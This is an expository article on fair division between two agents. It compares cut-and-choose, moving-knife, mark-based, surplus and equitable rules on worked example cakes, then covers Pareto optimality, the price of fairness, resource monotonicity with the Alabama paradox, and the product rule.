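Segal-Halevi and Sziklai independently found a version that also works for agents who are not hungry. A screen shows a value that rises from zero, and both agents move their knives to keep their pieces worth that much. If a knife reaches a stretch that is worthless to its owner, the value on the screen stops rising while the owner moves the knife across the stretch. Any agent further to the right also moves their knife, to keep the value of their own piece constant. The value on the screen then starts rising again.

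In the six-slice cake, for example, A takes the left side. The two middle slices are worthless to B, and A's second slice is worthless to A.

| Value on the screen | A's knife | B's knife | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.303 | 0.79 | 2 to 4 | B crosses the two middle slices |
| 0.385 | 1 to 2 | 4.54 to 5.54 | A crosses the second slice and B keeps pace |
| 0.500 | 2.375 | 6 | B's knife reaches the end |

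The cut falls at 2.375, and both agents get exactly half. A cut at 4 would be much better for A and no worse for B.

### The procedures on one cake

The table shows what each procedure does on the vanilla and chocolate cake when both agents follow the usual cautious strategies and report honestly. Only Austin's procedure needs two cuts. Because p is exactly 1/2, Rule 5b does not apply, so both versions of the surplus procedure give the same result.

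| Procedure | Cut | A's relative value | B's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, A cuts | 3/8 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Cut-and-choose, B cuts | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Cut-and-choose, a coin decides who cuts | 3/8 or 1/2 | 0.583 on average | 0.563 on average |
| Banach and Knaster's trimming | 3/8 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Moving knife from the left | 3/8 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Moving knife from the right | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
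| Austin's two knives | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Leftmost mark | 3/8 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Rightmost mark | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Midpoint of the marks | 7/16 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| Surplus procedure, 2006 and 2007 | 7/16 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| Equitable cut | 3/7 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

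## Pareto optimality: what the procedures achieve

All the one-cut procedures for two agents give each agent at least half of the cake if both play cautiously, but the resulting division may not be Pareto-optimal. A division is Pareto-optimal if no other division would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Endriss notes that this test, like the two fairness tests, does not require comparing one agent's values with another's. A very unfair division can be Pareto-optimal, such as one that gives the whole cake to a hungry agent.

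Whether a procedure passes depends on three choices:

- How strict the test is. Weak Pareto optimality rules out only alternatives that are strictly better for both agents. Full Pareto optimality also rules out those that help one agent and leave the other's value unchanged.
- Which divisions count as alternatives. They can be the other one-cut divisions, or all divisions, however many cuts they need.
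- Whether the agents are hungry, or one of them sees no value in a stretch that the other wants.

For a one-cut division that gives each agent at least half, the answers are as follows.

| Agents | Alternatives | Weakly Pareto-optimal | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | One-cut divisions | Always | Always |
| Not both hungry | One-cut divisions | Always | Not always |
| Hungry or not, additive utility | All divisions | Not always | Not always |

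Agents with connected utility gain nothing from extra cuts, so for them only the one-cut alternatives matter.

### The dispute over cut-and-choose

Brams and colleagues call cut-and-choose efficient, meaning fully Pareto-optimal. In a footnote they add that an envy-free division among n people with n − 1 parallel cuts is always efficient.

Hill replied with the same cake that leaves the surplus procedure undefined. One agent, E, values all of it evenly, and the other, Q, values only the first and last quarters. If E cuts, the cut falls at 1/2 and each agent gets exactly half, although a cut at 1/4 would give E three quarters and still give Q half. Cut-and-choose is therefore not Pareto-optimal here, even among one-cut divisions. If Q cuts, the result depends on which half-point Q picks. A cut at 1/4 or 3/4 is Pareto-optimal, but a cut at 1/2 is not.

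Hill and Morrison use the same cake to claim more strongly that cut-and-choose is "not weak Pareto optimal, not even among 1-cut allocations". This is a mistake by their own definition, under which a division fails weak Pareto optimality only if another division gives both players more. Q has exactly half before and after the change. No single cut gives both agents more than half. If E's piece is longer than 1/2, Q's piece is shorter than 1/2 and contains value from only one of the two quarters that Q likes, so Q gets at most half. The example disproves full Pareto optimality but not weak Pareto optimality.

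The stronger conclusion would be correct for agents with additive utility if the alternatives included divisions with two cuts. Q could take [0, 1/4] and [11/12, 1] and E the stretch between them, and each would value their share at two thirds of the cake.

Hill's other early example is a square cake. One player values only the top half and the other only the bottom half. A vertical cut down the middle gives each player half of what they value, although a horizontal cut could give both players all of it. This refutes the claim when the cake can have any shape and be cut in any direction, but not when the cake lies along a line. Both players value the square evenly from left to right, so no vertical cut can give both more than half.

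Hill (2008) accepts in *Cutting Cakes Correctly* that cut-and-choose is Pareto-optimal on an interval if the agents have continuous measures and agree about which parts are worthless. This must mean optimal among one-cut divisions, since two hungry agents can often both do better with more cuts.

Brams and colleagues did assume this agreement about worthless parts, so their claim about cut-and-choose is correct if the only alternatives considered are one-cut divisions. The claim is false if either condition is dropped. Barbanel and colleagues, with Brams among them, later stated both conditions explicitly. They credit the general theorem to the mathematician David Gale and note that he left the assumption about worthless parts implicit.

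### Why no fair cut fails the weak test

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that cut-and-choose is weakly Pareto-optimal for agents with connected utility, hungry or not. Suppose the cutter cuts at their half-point x and the chooser takes the right piece. The cutter can get more than half in only two ways:

- The cutter keeps the left side and the cut moves to the right. The chooser then gets part of the piece they already have, so they cannot gain.
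- The cutter takes the right side and the cut moves to the left of x. The chooser then gets part of the piece they turned down, so they cannot gain either.

The proof assumes that the cutter is cautious. If A cut the vanilla and chocolate cake at 0.6 by mistake, B would take the left piece, worth 0.6 to B, and leave A with a piece worth 0.267 to A. Both would do better if the cut were at 0.39 and A took the left piece, which would give A 0.52 and B 0.61.

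A similar argument covers every fair cut, however the agents arrive at it. Take a cut at x that gives A, on the left, and B, on the right, at least half each. If the agents keep their sides, moving the cut takes cake from one of them, who cannot gain. Now suppose that they swap sides:

- If the new cut is at x or further right, A's new piece lies inside [x, c], which A values at half or less.
- If the new cut is at x or further left, B's new piece lies inside [0, x], which B values at half or less.

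In each case, one agent does no better than before. The following are therefore weakly Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions: the rightmost-mark, leftmost-mark and midpoint rules, the moving knife, and the equitable cut in the better of its two orders. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai give a separate proof for the rightmost-mark rule.

This result does not apply to Austin's procedure, which makes two cuts. The procedure's division of the vanilla and chocolate cake is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, since a single cut at 0.45 is better for both agents.

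### Hungry agents

For hungry agents, every cut at or between the two half-points is fully Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions. This follows from Gale's theorem, and the proof that Barbanel and colleagues give becomes very short for two agents.

When both agents are hungry, no other one-cut division Pareto-improves on an envy-free cut at x. If the other division also cuts at x, the agents have only swapped pieces, and neither gains because neither envied the other. If it cuts further right, the new right-hand piece is only part of [x, c]. The hungry agent who receives it values it strictly less than [x, c], which they valued no more than their original piece, so they lose. If it cuts further left, whoever gets the new left-hand piece loses for the same reason.

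Weak and full optimality are equivalent for these agents. If a change helped one agent and left the other's value unchanged, the agent who gained could give the other a thin slice next to the cut, leaving both better off than at the start.

Many Pareto-optimal cuts are unfair. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, every cut with A on the left is Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions, but only those from 3/8 to 1/2 are fair. Cuts with B on the left are not Pareto-optimal if both agents get some cake. For example, a cut at 0.45 with B on the left gives A 0.40 and B 0.45. A cut at 0.55 with A on the left also gives B 0.45, but gives A 0.70.

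### Stretches that only one agent wants

On Hill's cake, the rightmost-mark rule avoids the waste. E marks 1/2, and Q marks 3/4, the rightmost of Q's half-points. The referee cuts at 3/4, so Q gets the last quarter, worth half to Q, and E gets three quarters. This division is fully Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions. If E had more than three quarters, Q would have less than half. Q would need a piece longer than three quarters to get more than half, which would leave E with less than one quarter.

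The rule works on Hill's cake because the stretch that is worthless to Q surrounds Q's half-points, so Q's mark moves to the end of it. The rule can't help if the worthless stretch lies elsewhere between the two marks, as on this cake from Segal-Halevi and Sziklai:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both agents value the whole cake at 8, and each has a single half-point, A's at 2/3 and B's at 2. The rightmost-mark rule cuts at 2, which gives A 6 and B 4. A cut at 1 would still give A 6, and B would get all 8. The cut at 1 is the only fair cut that is Pareto-optimal. Compared with it, any fair cut further left gives A less and B no more, and any fair cut further right gives B less and A no more.

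| Procedure | Cut | A's relative value | B's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost mark | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Surplus procedure | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Midpoint of the marks | 1.333 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| Equitable cut | 1.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Rightmost mark | 2.000 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

Only the surplus procedure finds the best cut, which is at 1. Each agent then gets all of the surplus that they value, because the part A values lies in the first slice and the part B values lies in the second. On some other cakes, the surplus procedure is also wasteful. Suppose A values only the two ends of the surplus interval, and values them equally, while B values the whole interval evenly. The procedure then cuts in the middle of the gap between the ends. If the cut moved to the left end of the gap, A would lose nothing and B would get more.

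Segal-Halevi and Sziklai originally designed this cake to prove that a fair and fully Pareto-optimal rule must sometimes make an agent worse off when the cake grows.

### Fair and Pareto-optimal at once

Barbanel and colleagues prove that there is always a one-cut division for two agents that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions, whether or not the agents are hungry.

To see why, take a one-cut division with the largest sum of relative values among those that give each agent at least half. A largest sum exists because values change continuously with the cut and the set of fair cuts includes its endpoints. If another one-cut division were better for one agent and at least as good for the other, it would also give both agents at least half and would have a larger sum, which is impossible.

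The proof by Barbanel and colleagues constructs the division. It starts from the equitable cut, with the agents on the sides that give both at least half. If this division is wasteful, the cut can slide across a stretch that is worthless to its owner, which adds value to the other agent's piece. On the four-slice cake, sliding the cut from 1.5 to 1 raises B's value from 6 to 8.

If both agents have exactly half, the referee must also try swapping their sides and pick the move with the largest gain. This happens on the six-slice cake whose two middle slices are worthless to B, where the equitable cut is at 2.375. The cut can move to 2 with B on the left, or to 4 with A on the left. The referee moves it to 4 because A gains more there.

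The final cut may no longer be equitable. On the four-slice cake, the equitable cut gives both agents a value of three quarters under one assignment of the pieces and one quarter under the other. Neither division is Pareto optimal, so no one-cut division of this cake is both equitable and Pareto optimal.

With three agents, fairness and optimality can conflict outright. Barbanel and colleagues give this cake, on which each agent's value is uniform within each part:

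| Agent | [0, 1/6] | [1/6, 1/3] | [1/3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

B and C value the cake evenly, so their pieces must have the same length d, or one will envy the other. Each must get at least a third, so d is at least 1/3.

Suppose d is greater than 1/3. If A has the leftmost piece, it is shorter than 1/3 and worth at most 1/3 to A. A values the rightmost piece at d, and so envies its owner. If A has another piece, it lies to the right of 1/3, so A values it at its length, which is less than 1/3, and again envies someone. The only envy-free divisions therefore cut the cake into three equal lengths, and everyone gets exactly one third.

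These divisions are wasteful because A could take [0, 1/6], which is still worth a third to A, and B and C could split the rest and get 5/12 each. But A would then value the rightmost piece at 5/12 and envy its owner. Any improvement on a fair division is also fair with two agents but may not be with three, so the argument about the largest sum fails.

The guarantee of weak optimality can also fail with three agents. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai use six slices, worth 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 to one agent and 2, 3, 1, 1, 5 and 0 to each of the other two. A knife moving from the left gives the first agent slice 1, worth 2, and the others 5 each. All three would do better if the first agent took slice 6, worth 4, and a cut after slice 3 gave the others 6 each.

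### What a single cut costs

Agents who can use several pieces may lose a lot if the divider cuts only once. Hill and Morrison divide a cake into four quarters. A values the first and third at 0.4 each and the others at 0.1 each, and B has the opposite tastes. Both agents are hungry and both half-points are at 1/2, so every fair one-cut division gives each agent exactly 0.5. With three cuts, each agent can have their two favourite quarters, which they value at 0.8 in total.

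Hill and Morrison use this cake to refute the claim that the surplus procedure is Pareto-optimal. Their objection is valid if the alternatives include divisions with several cuts, but it does not apply to agents with connected utility. Each such agent would value their share of the three-cut division at only 0.4, the value of their best single quarter, which is less than they get from one cut.

The loss can be larger than in this example. Suppose a cake has 2k equal slices, A wants only the odd-numbered ones, and B wants only the even-numbered ones. With 2k − 1 cuts, both agents get everything they want, for a total relative value of 2. With one cut, the total is highest when A gets the left piece, and it is at most 1 + 1/k, or 1.25 for eight slices. As k grows, the loss approaches a factor of two. It cannot exceed this, because a fair cut gives the agents a total of at least 1 and no division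 can give them more than 2.

Barbanel and Brams (2011), in *Two-Person Cake-Cutting*, determine how many cuts two hungry agents need for a division that is envy-free, equitable and Pareto-optimal among all divisions. They assume that both agents report their densities to a referee, who computes the ratio of A's density to B's at each point of the cake. A division is Pareto-optimal among all divisions exactly when, for some threshold α, this ratio is at least α throughout A's share and at most α throughout B's.

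If no threshold separates the shares, A holds a part with a lower ratio than some part of B's share. If they trade pieces of these parts that A values equally, B gains. On the cake with four quarters, a cut at 1/2 gives A the second quarter, where the ratio is 1/4, and B the third, where it is 4. If they swap these quarters, each gains 0.3.

Now suppose that a threshold α does separate the shares, and A trades a part P of its share for a part R of B's. A's value for P is at least α times B's, and A's value for R is at most α times B's. So if A gains from the trade, B values R more than P, and so loses.

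The referee first gives each part of the cake to the agent with the higher density there. If one agent then has a higher relative value, that agent gives some cake to the other, starting where the ratio of their densities is closest to 1, until the two values are equal. The result is also envy-free, because if the common value were below half, both agents would gain by swapping shares and the division would not be Pareto-optimal.

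Sometimes one cut is enough, as these four examples from the paper show:

| A's density | B's density | Cuts needed | Value to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 up to 0.6, then 0.25 | 0.625 up to 0.4, then 1.25 | 1 | 0.682 |
| 2x | 1 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 on the four quarters | 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 on the four quarters | 3 | 0.600 |
| 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 on the four quarters | 1 | 3 | 0.545 |

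In the last two rows, both half-points are at 1/2, so a single fair cut gives each agent only 0.5. One cut is also enough for the vanilla and chocolate cake. The ratio is 4/3 on the vanilla and 2/3 on the chocolate, so a threshold of 4/3 separates the shares for every cut from 3/8 to 1/2. All the fair cuts are therefore Pareto-optimal among all divisions of that cake.

If A's density is made up of m constant pieces and B's of n, then m + n − 2 cuts are always enough for a division with all three properties. If the pieces may be sloping straight lines, the bound is m + n − 1. No fixed number of cuts is enough for every cake, even if both densities rise steadily from left to right. Barbanel and Brams also construct a density that oscillates faster and faster towards one end of the cake, and such a division then needs infinitely many cuts. They warn that developers who divide a beachfront this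 way might end up with strips too narrow to build on.

Brams, Feldman and colleagues, in *On Maxsum Fair Cake Divisions*, also allow any number of pieces, but choose the envy-free division with the largest sum of relative values. For two agents, this division is always Pareto-optimal, even if they are not hungry, but for three it may not be. In their example, agents 1 and 2 each slightly prefer a different section of the cake, and agent 3 would envy agent 1 if agent 1 got all of its preferred section. The envy-free division with the largest sum therefore gives agents 1 and 2 shares of both sections, and both would gain by trading.

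### What fairness costs when there is one cut

Aumann and Dombb, in *The Efficiency of Fair Division with Connected Pieces*, study how much welfare the agents lose by requiring a fair division when each agent gets a single interval. They measure welfare by either the sum of the agents' relative values or the smaller of the two values. The sum treats the whole cake as equally valuable to everyone. The price of a fairness requirement is the highest welfare of any division into single intervals, divided by the highest welfare of one that meets the requirement. The price is 1 when the requirement does not lower the highest possible welfare.

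If welfare is the value of the agent who gets less, the price of fairness for two agents is 1 for proportionality, envy-freeness and equitability. A division that maximizes this value gives each agent at least half the cake by their own valuation, so it is proportional and envy-free. The equitable cut, with the pieces assigned in the better order, is such a division, because moving the cut takes cake from one agent and so cannot raise the smaller value.

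If welfare is the sum of the agents' values, Aumann and Dombb's general formulas bound the price for two agents by about 1.52 for proportionality and envy-freeness, and by 2 for equitability. A direct argument lowers all three bounds to 3/2. Let w be the value that both agents get from the equitable cut in its better order, so w is at least 1/2 and the sum is 2w. Moving the cut can raise one agent's value to at most 1 and cannot raise the other's above w, so the sum is at most 1 + w. In the other order, both agents get 1 − w at the same cut, so the sum is at most 2 − w, which is no more than 1 + w. The price of equitability is therefore at most (1 + w)/(2w), which is 3/2 when w = 1/2 and less when w is larger. The equitable division is also proportional and envy-free, so the other two prices cannot be higher.

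An example by Aumann and Dombb shows that the price can come as close to 3/2 as we like. One agent values only the thin strip from 0.49 to 0.51, and the other values the whole cake evenly. Both have their half-point at 0.5, so a fair cut gives each half. Moving the cut to 0.51 gives the first agent everything they want and leaves the second with 0.49, which raises the sum of their values from 1 to 1.49. As the strip gets thinner, the sum approaches 1.5.

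## When the cake grows

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Cake-cutting*, describe two siblings, Ann and Miriam, who inherit land from their father. They have just agreed on a division when they learn that he had recently bought another strip. They divide the larger estate by the same method, and Ann's new share is worth less to her than her original one.

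A rule is resource-monotonic if no agent's absolute value ever falls when the cake grows and the agents use the rule again. Here the cake grows from [0, L] to [0, L′], and each agent values every part of the old cake as before. An agent who had 6 out of 8 and now has 7 out of 10 has gained, even though their relative value has dropped from 75 to 70 per cent. The new part is added at the right-hand end, which matters for some of the results below.

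If a rule always gives each agent a definite value, the same condition also covers a cake that shrinks at that end. Suppose a shared meeting room has to close an hour early. Under the condition, neither team would be worse off with the extra hour, so neither can gain from losing it.

### Why anyone would want this

The best-known failure comes from the United States House of Representatives. The country once divided House seats among the states by Hamilton's method, which gives each state its exact proportional share, rounded down, and then gives the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions. After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, noticed that Alabama would lose a seat if the House grew from 299 to 300 seats.

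A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three states have populations of 6, 6 and 2 million:

| Seats in total | Exact shares | Seats under Hamilton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29, 4.29, 1.43 | 4, 4, 2 |
| 11 | 4.71, 4.71, 1.57 | 5, 5, 1 |

With 10 seats, one seat is left over, and the small state gets it because it has the largest fraction. With 11, two seats are left over, and the large states now have larger fractions than the small state.

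Legislators eventually adopted a method that avoids the paradox, although it does not guarantee each state its exact share rounded up or down. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai take this as indirect evidence that people sometimes care as much about monotonicity as about proportionality. The evidence is a single case involving strong political interests, and they knew of no experiment on the question.

The economist William Thomson gives a more general reason, the replacement principle that if circumstances change and nobody in the group is responsible, everyone's welfare should move in the same direction. There is also a practical reason, since an agent who expects to lose from a new division has a motive to keep quiet about a newly discovered strip of land.

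The agents may have to move the old cut to keep the division both connected and fair. The new strip touches only the right-hand agent's land, so if they kept the old cut and split the strip, the other agent would get a separate plot, which is useless to someone with connected utility. If the right-hand agent took the whole strip, the other agent might have less than half of the enlarged cake.

### How cut-and-choose fails

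Segal-Halevi and Sziklai use a cake of four slices, to which they add a fifth that is worth 2 to each agent:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On the small cake, A cuts at 2 and B takes the right piece, worth 6 to B. On the large cake, A's total is 6, so A cuts at 3. Both pieces are now worth 5 to B, so B gets 5. When the cake grows, B's value falls from 6 to 5 and A's rises from 2 to 3.

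A knife that moves from the left produces the same two divisions. It stops at A's half-point on the small cake and at 3, the half-point of both agents, on the large cake.

B is worse off because the added slice moves A's half-point one slice to the right. B loses the part between 2 and 3, which is worth 3 to B, and gains the new slice, which is worth only 2. An agent can lose even when the added slice is worth nothing to them. In the example of Alice and Bob's chocolate cake, Bob cares only about the line of candies. If the cake ends at 0.98 and Alice cuts, she cuts at 0.49 and Bob gets all the candies. If the cake grows by 0.02 at the right-hand end, Alice cuts at 0.50 and Bob gets only half of them.

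When the cake grows, a proportional rule may take away up to half of the value an agent had, but never more. The agent had at most the whole old cake, and now gets at least half of the enlarged cake's value, which is at least half of the old cake's value.

### Why the rightmost-mark rule never takes anything back

The rightmost-mark rule cuts at the half-point further to the right and gives the right-hand piece to the agent whose half-point it is. On the four-slice cake, B's half-point is at 8/3, so A gets a value of 8/3 and B gets 4. On the enlarged cake, both half-points are at 3, so both agents gain, with A getting 3 and B getting 5. A's relative value falls from two thirds to one half, which the definition permits.

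To prove that this always works, we first check that growth on the right never moves a mark to the left. An agent marks the rightmost point with half the cake's value to its left. When the cake grows, its total value to the agent rises or stays the same, so the agent has to go at least as far right to reach half of it.

Suppose the rightmost mark r on the small cake is B's, so A has [0, r] and B has exactly half. After the cake grows, there are two cases.

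- If B still owns the rightmost mark, it is now at some r′ at or to the right of r. B gets half of a total that has not fallen. A gets [0, r′], which contains A's old piece.
- If A now owns the rightmost mark, at l′, then A gets the right-hand piece and B gets [0, l′]. A values the two pieces equally, and [0, l′] contains A's old piece [0, r], because l′ lies to the right of B's new mark, which is itself at or to the right of r. So A has not lost. B's piece contains everything up to B's own new mark, which is worth half of the new total to B, so B has not lost either.

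In the second case the agents change sides. If the slice added to the four-slice cake is worth 4 to A and nothing to B, A's mark moves to 4 and B's stays at 8/3. A gets only the new slice, worth 4 instead of 8/3, and B gets the whole old cake, worth 8 instead of 4. The rule protects the value of an agent's share, but not the particular piece.

### The only such rule for hungry agents

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that, for hungry agents, any rule that gives connected pieces and is proportional, weakly Pareto-optimal and resource-monotonic must give the right-hand agent exactly half.

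Weak Pareto optimality prevents the rule from discarding any cake, since two hungry agents could both gain from sharing the discarded part. The rule must therefore divide the whole cake with one cut, either between the agents' half-points or at one of them.

Suppose h_A is to the left of h_B, scale the values so that the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent, and let s be A's value for the surplus interval. Suppose the rule gives B 1/2 + g, where g > 0. Now add a slice worth 2s to A and g/2 to B.

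1. A's new total is 1 + 2s, and half of it is 1/2 + s. This is A's value for [0, h_B], so A's new half-point is exactly where B's old one was.
2. B values everything to the right of h_B at 1/2 + g/2, which is more than half of B's new total, 1 + g/2. B's new half-point is therefore to the right of h_B.
3. A is still the left-hand agent, and a fair cut must be at h_B or further right. B gets at most 1/2 + g/2, which is less than 1/2 + g.

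So B loses whenever g is positive, and a monotonic rule must set g to zero. The rule has to divide the small cake before the next slice is known, and some slice would bring the two half-points close together and eliminate any surplus B had received.

We apply this argument to the vanilla and chocolate cake. Here s is 1/6, so we add a strip of strawberry worth 1/3 to A and only 0.02 to B. The table gives absolute values, with the original cake worth 1 to each agent.

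| Rule | Old cut | A | B | New cut | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost mark | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.520 |
| Midpoint of the marks | 0.438 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.505 | 0.670 | 0.515 |
| Equitable cut | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.507 | 0.671 | 0.513 |
| Rightmost mark | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.673 | 0.510 |

B loses under every rule except the last, which also gives B the least on the original cake. The surplus procedure cuts both cakes where the midpoint rule does, so B loses under it too.

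A monotonic rule therefore never gives the right-hand agent any of the surplus, however large it is. The siblings with farmland and coal could both have had well over half, but under a monotonic rule one of them gets exactly half. If the cake is unlikely to grow, that is a lot to give up for a guarantee that growth won't leave either agent worse off.

### Growth at the other end

The proof that the rightmost-mark rule is monotonic depends on the cake growing on the right. Reversing the failing example shows that the rule is not monotonic when the cake grows on the left. Suppose A values four slices at 1 each and B values them at 3, 3, 1 and 1. A's mark, at 2, is the rightmost, so B gets the two left-hand slices, worth 6. If a slice worth 2 to each agent is added on the left, both marks are at the end of the first old slice, and B's share falls to 5.

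By symmetry, the two theorems imply that for hungry agents the leftmost-mark rule is the only suitable one when the cake grows on the left. This rule and the one for growth on the right cut at different points whenever the agents' half-points differ, so no fair one-cut rule is monotonic for a cake that may grow at either end.

Whether this is a problem depends on the good. A road that can only be extended inland and a working day that starts at a fixed time but may finish later can each grow at only one end, so the agents can choose the rule that suits that end. Heirs who might acquire land on either side of their plot cannot do this, because they must make the first division before they know where the new land will be.

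### Full Pareto optimality and monotonicity conflict

The rightmost-mark rule is always weakly Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions, but it can waste cake when an agent is not hungry. No rule can repair this without losing monotonicity. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that, for agents with connected utility, a proportional and fully Pareto-optimal rule is never resource-monotonic. Their proof consists of one cake:

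| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As shown earlier, the only fair cut of the four original slices that is fully Pareto-optimal is at 1, which gives A 6 and B 8.

With the fifth slice, A values the cake at 14 and must get at least 7. If A has the left-hand piece, that piece must reach at least to 3, which leaves B with at most 2, less than the 4 that B is due. So A must have the right-hand piece, and that piece must start at 3 or earlier. B then has at most the first three slices, worth 6 to B. B loses at least 2, although the new slice is worth nothing to B.

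The rightmost-mark rule avoids this problem because it gives A 6 and B only 4 on the small cake. On the large cake, A's mark is at 3 and B's is at 2, so A takes the right-hand piece, worth 7, and B gets 6, which leaves both better off. If the fifth slice never appears, B has missed out on 4 with no benefit to anyone.

The proof relies on stretches of cake that only one agent values. If both agents are hungry, every fair cut is fully Pareto-optimal among one-cut divisions, so the rightmost-mark rule is proportional, fully Pareto-optimal and monotonic. The same is true if the agents agree on which stretches are worthless.

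This result is fragile. If each zero on the four original slices is changed to 0.01, both agents are hungry there, and the rightmost-mark rule still cuts just before 2. Compared with a cut at 1, this raises A's value by 0.01 and lowers B's from 8 to about 4. The division is now fully Pareto optimal, since moving the cut back would lower A's value, but B loses almost as much as before.

### Three rules that give up something else

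If the rightmost-mark rule seems too harsh on one agent, a divider can give up another property. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai compare three rules, each of which works for any number of agents.

The exactly-proportional rule gives each of two agents a piece worth exactly half the cake to them and throws away the rest. The owner of the leftmost mark gets the part up to that mark, and the other agent gets the next stretch that they value at half the cake. The rule is monotonic because half of a larger total is at least as much as half of a smaller one. But it is not even weakly Pareto-optimal. If A wants only the left half of a cake and B only the right half, the rule gives each of them half of what they want, although a single cut could give each of them all of it. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai offer the rule only as a benchmark.

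The relative-equitable rule makes the equitable cut in the better of its two orders. It is proportional and weakly Pareto-optimal but not monotonic, as the strawberry example showed.

The absolute-equitable rule also gives both agents the same value, measured in absolute terms. It is weakly Pareto-optimal and monotonic. Suppose both agents have value w and the cake grows on the right. If the right-hand agent takes the new slice, both still have at least w. If the right-hand agent then has more, moving the cut to the right makes the two values equal, at w or more. The argument fails for relative values because growth makes the old pieces a smaller fraction of the total.

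The absolute-equitable rule is not proportional. If the whole cake is worth 1 to A and 100 to B, A's piece is worth at most 1 to A, so B's piece is also worth at most 1 to B, which is a hundredth of B's value for the whole cake.

One cake from the 2015 paper separates all these rules. Two slices are added to four:

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Added | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
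| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A's total rises from 12 to 22, and B's from 12 to 14. The agents get these absolute values:

| Rule | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, A cuts | 6.00 | 10.80 | 11.00 | 7.00 |
| Relative-equitable | 10.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 7.00 |
| Absolute-equitable | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.33 | 10.33 |
| Exactly-proportional | 6.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 | 7.00 |
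| Rightmost mark | 10.80 | 6.00 | 11.00 | 7.00 |

On the large cake, both agents' half-points are at 3, so every proportional rule must give A 11 and B 7. A proportional rule that gave B 10 on the small cake therefore gives B 3 less on the large one. The absolute-equitable rule avoids this loss, but it gives A only 10.33 out of 22, or 47 per cent. The exactly-proportional rule avoids it by discarding nearly all of the fourth slice on the small cake, which reduces B's share there by 4.8.

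If we replace each 5 with a larger number M, the relative-equitable rule lowers B's value from 2M to M + 2. As M grows, B's loss approaches half of its original value, which is the most an agent can lose under any proportional rule.

### Agents who can use several pieces

Most of these conflicts come from requiring that each agent get a single interval. If utility is additive and the divider may cut anywhere, the rule that maximises the product of the two agents' values is envy-free, fully Pareto-optimal and resource-monotonic. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, who were still looking for a rule with all these properties in 2015, later proved this for any number of agents.

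On the cake where cut-and-choose failed, the product rule gives A the first two slices and B the other two, for a product of 2 × 6 = 12. When the fifth slice arrives, A gets it too, so A's value rises from 2 to 4 while B's stays at 6. On the cake from the impossibility proof, A also gets the added slice, and A's value rises from 6 to 12 while B's stays at 8. In both cases A's share is now two separate intervals, which a single cut cannot produce.

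Suppose a division between agents A and B maximizes the product of their values for their own shares, u_A and u_B. Moving a small part of A's share to B cannot raise the product, so A's value for the part divided by u_A is at least B's value for it divided by u_B. Over the whole of A's share, A's ratios add up to 1, so B's add up to at most 1. B therefore values A's share at no more than u_B and does not envy A. By the same argument, A does not envy B.

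The condition also means that the ratio of A's density to B's is at least α = u_A/u_B throughout A's share and at most α throughout B's. Suppose the cake grows and the threshold rises from α to α′. The ratio is at most α throughout B's old share, so B keeps all of it, and B's new value u_B′ is at least u_B. A's new value is α′u_B′, which is at least αu_B, A's old value. If the threshold falls, the same argument works with A and B swapped.

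If the threshold stays at α when the cake grows, neither agent's value can fall. The sum u_A + αu_B is the area under the higher of two curves, A's density and α times B's density, and this area cannot shrink as the cake grows. The two terms of the sum are always equal, so neither term can shrink.

The product rule does not require the divider to compare the agents' values, because multiplying all of one agent's values by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant and leaves the best division unchanged. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai consider a large family of rules that maximise some function of the agents' values. The product rule is the only one in this family that is proportional and monotonic and always gives each agent a definite value. The rule that maximises the sum of absolute values, for example, is monotonic but can leave an agent with less than a fair share.

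The product rule no longer guarantees fairness when each agent must get one interval. On the six-slice cake that A values at 2 per slice and B values at 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1, every fair cut gives each agent 6, for a product of 36. The product rises to 40.5 if A gets a piece of length 2.25 at one end, worth 4.5 to A, and B gets the rest, worth 9 to B, but A then has only three eighths of the cake's value.

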